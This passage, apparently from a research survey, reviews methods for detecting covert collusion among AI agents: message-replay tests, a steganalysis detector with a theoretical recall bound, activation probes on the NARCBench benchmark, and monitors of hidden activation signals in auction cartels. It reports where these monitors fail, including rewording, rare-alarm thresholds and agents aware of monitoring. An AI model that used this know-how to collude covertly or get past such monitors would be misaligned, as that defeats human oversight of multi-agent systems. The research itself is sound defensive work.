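| Shared reward, speaker openly states her plan | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
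| Code and stated plan, in hours when they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated plan, in hours when they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | (same ten markets) |

The replay test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader had a recall of 60% for the markets with only a code but a false-alarm rate of 90%, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart. When it read only the messages of the seller who sent the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. Some of its false alarms may have been partly right, because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices even where nobody had instructions to collude.

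A positive result shows that an agent uses a private convention, but that convention may be harmless. The test also found nothing when two sellers shared a reward but had no code, although their interests were just as closely tied. It cannot detect coordination that depends on what the messages mean, because rewording leaves the meaning unchanged. The speaker's messages came from a script and the partner learned the code from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would work on conventions that agents develop themselves. The experiment also used only one underlying model, and the colluders had no warning of the test.

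### When the agents have different owners

To replay an agent's decisions, the overseer needs the agent's private inputs and a copy of its model. The operator of a marketplace where agents from several companies meet will usually have neither. The operator may see only the agents' messages, their tool calls (requests to other software), and when they act, and perhaps not all of those.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for covert collusion. Over repeated runs, it estimates the mutual information between what agents do and outcomes that colluders would care about, such as who wins an auction. It also checks whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the pattern, and looks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. A trained classifier combines these measures into one score. The overseer limits false alarms to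 1% by running the detector on innocent groups and setting a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.

Such a threshold works only if new innocent groups resemble the ones used to set it. Mohsin and Rahman found that their own monitor no longer met its promised false-alarm rate when the agents' instructions were worded differently. Companies on a shared marketplace would probably differ by much more than that.

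Ghanem has not yet measured the detector's performance, and the figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders. The paper does give a theoretical limit that applies to any detector with the same information. Let ε be the relative entropy between innocent and colluding records, which measures how much their probabilities differ, in units called nats. At a false-alarm rate of α,

recall ≤ α + √(ε/2)

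If ε is 0.005 and α is 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If the overseer sees only a random quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes independently to the difference, the limit falls to 3.5%.

The limit on recall rises as evidence accumulates. If 100 independent rounds each add 0.005 to ε, the whole record has an ε of 0.5 and recall can be at most 51%. A marketplace can combine evidence across rounds only if it keeps its records and can recognise the same agents when they return.

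## Detecting coordination from inside the models

When a language model writes a message, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, that never appear in the text. Two agents' activations can differ even when their messages look equally ordinary, so an overseer who can record them may detect coordination that is not visible in the public discussion. The usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

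### How a probe scores one agent and then a group

To train a probe, researchers collect messages from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest. For each message, they record the activations at a middle layer of the model as it processes the last word or word fragment. They rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit weights that separate the two kinds of message as well as possible. Scaled to a total length of 1, the weights form a direction d, and a new message with activations x gets the score

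s = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d_m x_m

If a model had only two activations and d were (0.6, 0.8), a message with activations 2 and 1 would score 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. A higher score means the activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

The overseer then has to turn the agents' scores into one score for the group. Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One rule takes the highest score, 3.0. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. The choice matters if all four agents score 2.8, perhaps because their topic raises everyone's score. The first rule gives this group 2.8, so it looks almost as suspicious as the first group, but the second rule gives it 0.

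Subtracting the averages in this way assumes that there are exactly two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman use a rule that works for any number. It compares each possible set of suspects C with the remaining agents R:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score in R) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|)

|C| and |R| are the numbers of agents in C and R. The group's score is the largest value of S(C), and the agents in the set C that gives this value are the suspects. In the example, S is 1.67 for the top agent alone, 2.50 for the top two and 1.56 for the top three, so the top two are the suspects.

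### NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, first published in April 2026, introduced a benchmark called NARCBench. Its core is 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, law and finance. In each, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with four honest agents and once with two of the four given a private channel and instructions to steer the vote. All the agents ran on the model Qwen3-32B.

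The researchers trained the probe on 16 fields and tested it on the one they had left out, repeating this for every field. They then took a probe trained on all the committees and tested it, without retraining, in two new kinds of setting. The first was six tasks, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, with 72 runs in total. The second was blackjack, where one colluder counts cards and passes the count to a partner in a privately agreed code. The table gives the AUROC for five ways of combining the agents.

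| How the monitor combines the agents | New committees | Six other tasks | Blackjack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Top two scores minus bottom two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Classifier trained on the spread and average of the scores | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on all four agents' activations | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the agents' activations, with no probe | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

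The five methods scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on average across the six tasks and blackjack, weighted equally. No method was best everywhere. Similarity separated the blackjack games perfectly but did little better than guessing on the other tasks, because colluding made agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others.

Even with a high AUROC in new settings, the probe missed most collusion when false alarms had to be rare. In later experiments with the model Llama-3.1-70B, subtracting the bottom scores from the top ones reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the six tasks, but recall was only 0.38 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That recall figure is rough because, with at most 36 honest runs, a 1% limit allows no false alarms at all. In larger groups of eight agents, two of them colluding, the AUROC on the six tasks fell to between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the method.

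In blackjack, the researchers also compared the probe's scores for different agents reading the same message. Over 39 hands, the colluder's partner averaged +0.29 while reading the coded messages, and the honest players averaged −1.41. This resembles the previous section's comparison of partner and outsider, but here nobody changed the wording. The partner had the private discussion of the code in its context, so the gap may reflect that discussion as much as the decoding.

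### A monitor trained only on normal traffic

A probe trained on examples of collusion may miss kinds it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) instead trained a monitor only on normal communication. They studied agents that can pass activations directly to one another rather than text, which is faster but leaves nothing to read in the transcript.

In their simulated auctions, cartel members tried to keep bids low. One member could send another a hidden signal, designed by the researchers to make a low bid more likely. The monitor examines each exchange in up to three steps, and an exchange has to look suspicious at one step to reach the next:

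1. It measures how unusual the transmitted activations are, as their average squared distance from normal, in standard deviations.
2. It compares the receiver's bidding with a matched run, preferably one where the signal was blocked. The score rises if the signal lowered the expected bid or otherwise changed the probabilities of different bids.
3. It checks whether a second model, trained to compress and reconstruct normal exchanges, has trouble reconstructing this one.

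The average AUROC was 0.993 over four models when the sender and receiver ran on the same model, and 0.854 when they ran on different models. Different models represent information differently, so Kaur and colleagues had to fit a translation from one model's activations to the other's, again using only normal exchanges.

Both figures count open collusion in text as well as collusion through the hidden channel, so they don't measure how well the monitor detects the hidden kind alone. A separate test with 25 to 100 bidders counted only the hidden kind. The AUROC was between 0.917 and 1.000, reaching 1.000 in every test with 75 or 100 bidders. But all the bidders shared one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and each setting had at most 12 groups of test cases, each with one guilty case and three innocent ones.

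The monitor's task in the larger auctions was also easier than one might expect from the number of bidders. With 100 bidders, 20 of them in the cartel, the monitor examined 20 scheduled exchanges between known cartel members. An overseer who didn't know the cartel's members would face 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs.

In these tests the second step had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own in every setting, while the first and third never exceeded 0.667. The success therefore came mainly from seeing how the receiver bid without the signal. This method is closer to the altered-message experiments in the previous section than to a probe. It requires a matched run for every suspicious exchange, which a real overseer would have to produce by replaying the agents' decisions.

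### Refusers who received the same instruction

In NARCBench, all the colluders and none of the honest agents received an instruction to collude. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. NARCBench's designers recognised this risk, so they varied the wording of the scenarios and gave some honest agents forceful personalities. They also argued that success in new settings was evidence that the probes were not just detecting the instruction. They did not test agents that know about the scheme but do not take part, leaving that for future work.

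Mohsin and Rahman ran such a test. They reused the 50 committee scenarios, with agents running on Qwen3-14B, and added refusers. A refuser gets the same instruction and private invitation as a colluder, plus a note that it has decided not to go along. It then turns its partners down in the private channel. A monitor should be able to tell refusers from colluders if it detects the agent's decision, but not if it detects only the instruction.

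A probe trained by NARCBench's method distinguished colluders from refusers about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which measures how far an agent's activations are from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that had a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

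The obvious remedy is to include refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent examples during training. The resulting probe, which Mohsin and Rahman call the hard-negative probe, separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. It also caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the refusers' prompts still contained one sentence that the colluders' prompts did not, and the probe might have been detecting that sentence.

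To find out, the researchers ran the agents' messages through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private messages. Colluders and refusers now had the same context as an honest agent and differed only in what they had written in public. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Most of the earlier separation had therefore come from the prompts and private messages, although the new inputs were also unlike those the probe was trained on. The fall was smaller in a code-review task (to 0.75) and with two other models (to 0.77 and 0.80), so the agents' public messages carried some of the signal too.

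Some colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The hard-negative probe still raised an alarm in 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when the colluders acted and 5% for refusers. During a live discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

A classifier can distinguish colluders from honest agents with little access to the model. One that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size reached an AUROC of 0.88, but only 0.54, close to chance, when distinguishing colluders from refusers. A probe's high score on colluders versus honest agents is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything specific to collusion.

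### Why scoring after the vote inflates the results

If an attempt counts as successful only when every colluder votes for the target, every successful case contains votes that honest groups rarely cast. A monitor that sees the votes can therefore identify the successful cases without detecting coordination, as the simple vote rule in the previous section did. Two language models that read the public discussion each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 before it.

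Counting only successful attempts also makes detection easier, because it leaves out those the committee resisted. Of 1,000 attempts, 412 succeeded. The hard-negative probe detected 98% of successful attempts when scoring after the vote, but 86% of all attempts when scoring before the vote. According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench also scored its committees after the vote.

### Evidence that probes can detect more than an instruction

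To separate the decision to collude from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. All of them had received the same prompt, so a probe could not separate the two groups by detecting the instruction. The researchers trained the probe on the refusers and on 674 clear joiners, who had agreed in private and also voted for the target.

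This decision probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe. This is fairly good evidence that activations contain some information about an agent's decision. However, because the agents chose for themselves, joiners also wrote different messages from refusers, and the probe may partly be responding to those.

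The decision probe was much weaker as an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 19% of attempts. Training it on more kinds of innocent agents raised this to 45%, though the researchers describe that version as exploratory. Increasing the number of joiner examples from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement, whatever the agents have agreed to do.

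In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the model instead of giving it as an instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders, without the instruction that had prompted them, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. They then gave every agent the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. Agents with the trained-in goal voted for the target 96% of the time in a pilot, and the others never did.

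The hard-negative probe was trained only on agents with instructions, but it also separated agents with the trained-in goal from those trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. So the probe does not depend on an instruction being present. It still reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The two methods that used only the public text reached 0.76 and 0.81 on all messages. However, training on colluders' replies may have left traces of their style as well as their goal, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

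The threshold did not carry over to these agents. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the hard-negative probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups trained on honest replies and 28% of groups using the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but detected only 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal.

Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mainly detect that an agent has a collusive goal it has not refused, wherever the goal came from. In an experiment that fits this reading, they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations during writing, and attempts succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not reduce the success rate. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the goal and the decision to act on it seem to be partly separate.

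A probe that detects such goals would be useful if an agent had been hacked or had picked up a goal during fine-tuning. An operator who can see a suspicious instruction in the prompt doesn't need a probe to find it.

It is less clear whether probes can detect collusion that nobody asked for. NARCBench's designers tested their probes on pairs of agents who had to approve or reject each other's work but could not send each other enough of it for a proper check. They labeled 229 of the 480 rounds as having at least one colluding agent. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Some of the agents labeled as colluding may only have judged badly. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on released examples from the same kind of experiment, its AUROC was 0.50. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89, because those agents had discussed the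 collusion openly.

### What an alarm is worth when collusion is rare

Suppose again that one group in 1,000 colludes, or 100 out of 100,000. At its best, with a recall of 0.45 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the decision probe would flag 45 colluding groups and 999 innocent ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would be poor grounds for punishing anyone, but it could help an overseer decide where to look. Investigating the 1,044 flagged groups would uncover 45 cases of collusion, compared with about one if the same number of groups were chosen at random.

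A stricter threshold gives fewer but better alarms:

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Recall | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision probe | 1% | 0.45 | 4% |
| Decision probe | 0.1% | 0.24 | 19% |
| Hard-negative probe | 1% | 0.86 | 8% |
| Hard-negative probe | 0.1% | 0.70 | 41% |

The hard-negative probe looks much better here, but its recall comes mostly from detecting instructions. The rows for the 0.1% false-alarm limit are also uncertain, because that limit allowed only about four false alarms in the whole test. Real groups may trigger more false alarms than the benchmark did, especially if honest agents often make plans in private. Recall also falls when agents know a monitor is watching them.

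An overseer who checks a flagged group again should use different evidence the second time, such as a replay test or an examination of who benefited. An alarm from the decision probe at the 1% setting multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.45/0.01 = 45. Two alarms with independent errors would multiply them by 45², or 2,025, and about two-thirds of the groups flagged twice would be guilty. But if the overseer ran the same probe again, a group of honest coordinators that had set it off once would probably do so again.

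### Who can see the activations

A probe needs the activations of every agent it monitors. A company that runs all its agents on open models can record these activations, and so can the provider of a closed model. A customer who reaches a closed model only over the internet usually can't. OpenAI ran the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so in principle it could have used probes on all of them. But the group probes described here have been tested on discussions with at most eight agents, and about 1,200 agents used the board in that incident.

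When the agents belong to different companies, a marketplace operator usually can't record their activations, for the same reason it can't replay their decisions. Each provider could run a probe on its own model and share only the scores, but the marketplace would have to trust those scores, even from a company whose agent was profiting from the collusion. If one company refused, the marketplace might be missing a colluder's score, which would weaken any rule that compares the agents.

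Scores from different models also need a common scale. Each NARCBench probe was trained for a single model, using examples of that model colluding. Thresholds also need adjusting when the task changes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe and its threshold between committee and code-review tasks, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They could correct this with examples of honest work on the new task, but a marketplace would need such examples for every combination of model and task.

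A platform can still reduce collusion when it has access to the internals of only some agents. In the auctions, Kaur and colleagues replaced the hidden signals of some cartel members with normal activations, or reran their decisions without the cartel's goal. They gave the rest written instructions to bid independently. Intervening in a quarter of the cartel's agents lowered the share of low bids by 16 percentage points, and intervening in three-quarters lowered it by 39 points. Written instructions alone lowered it by 2 points.
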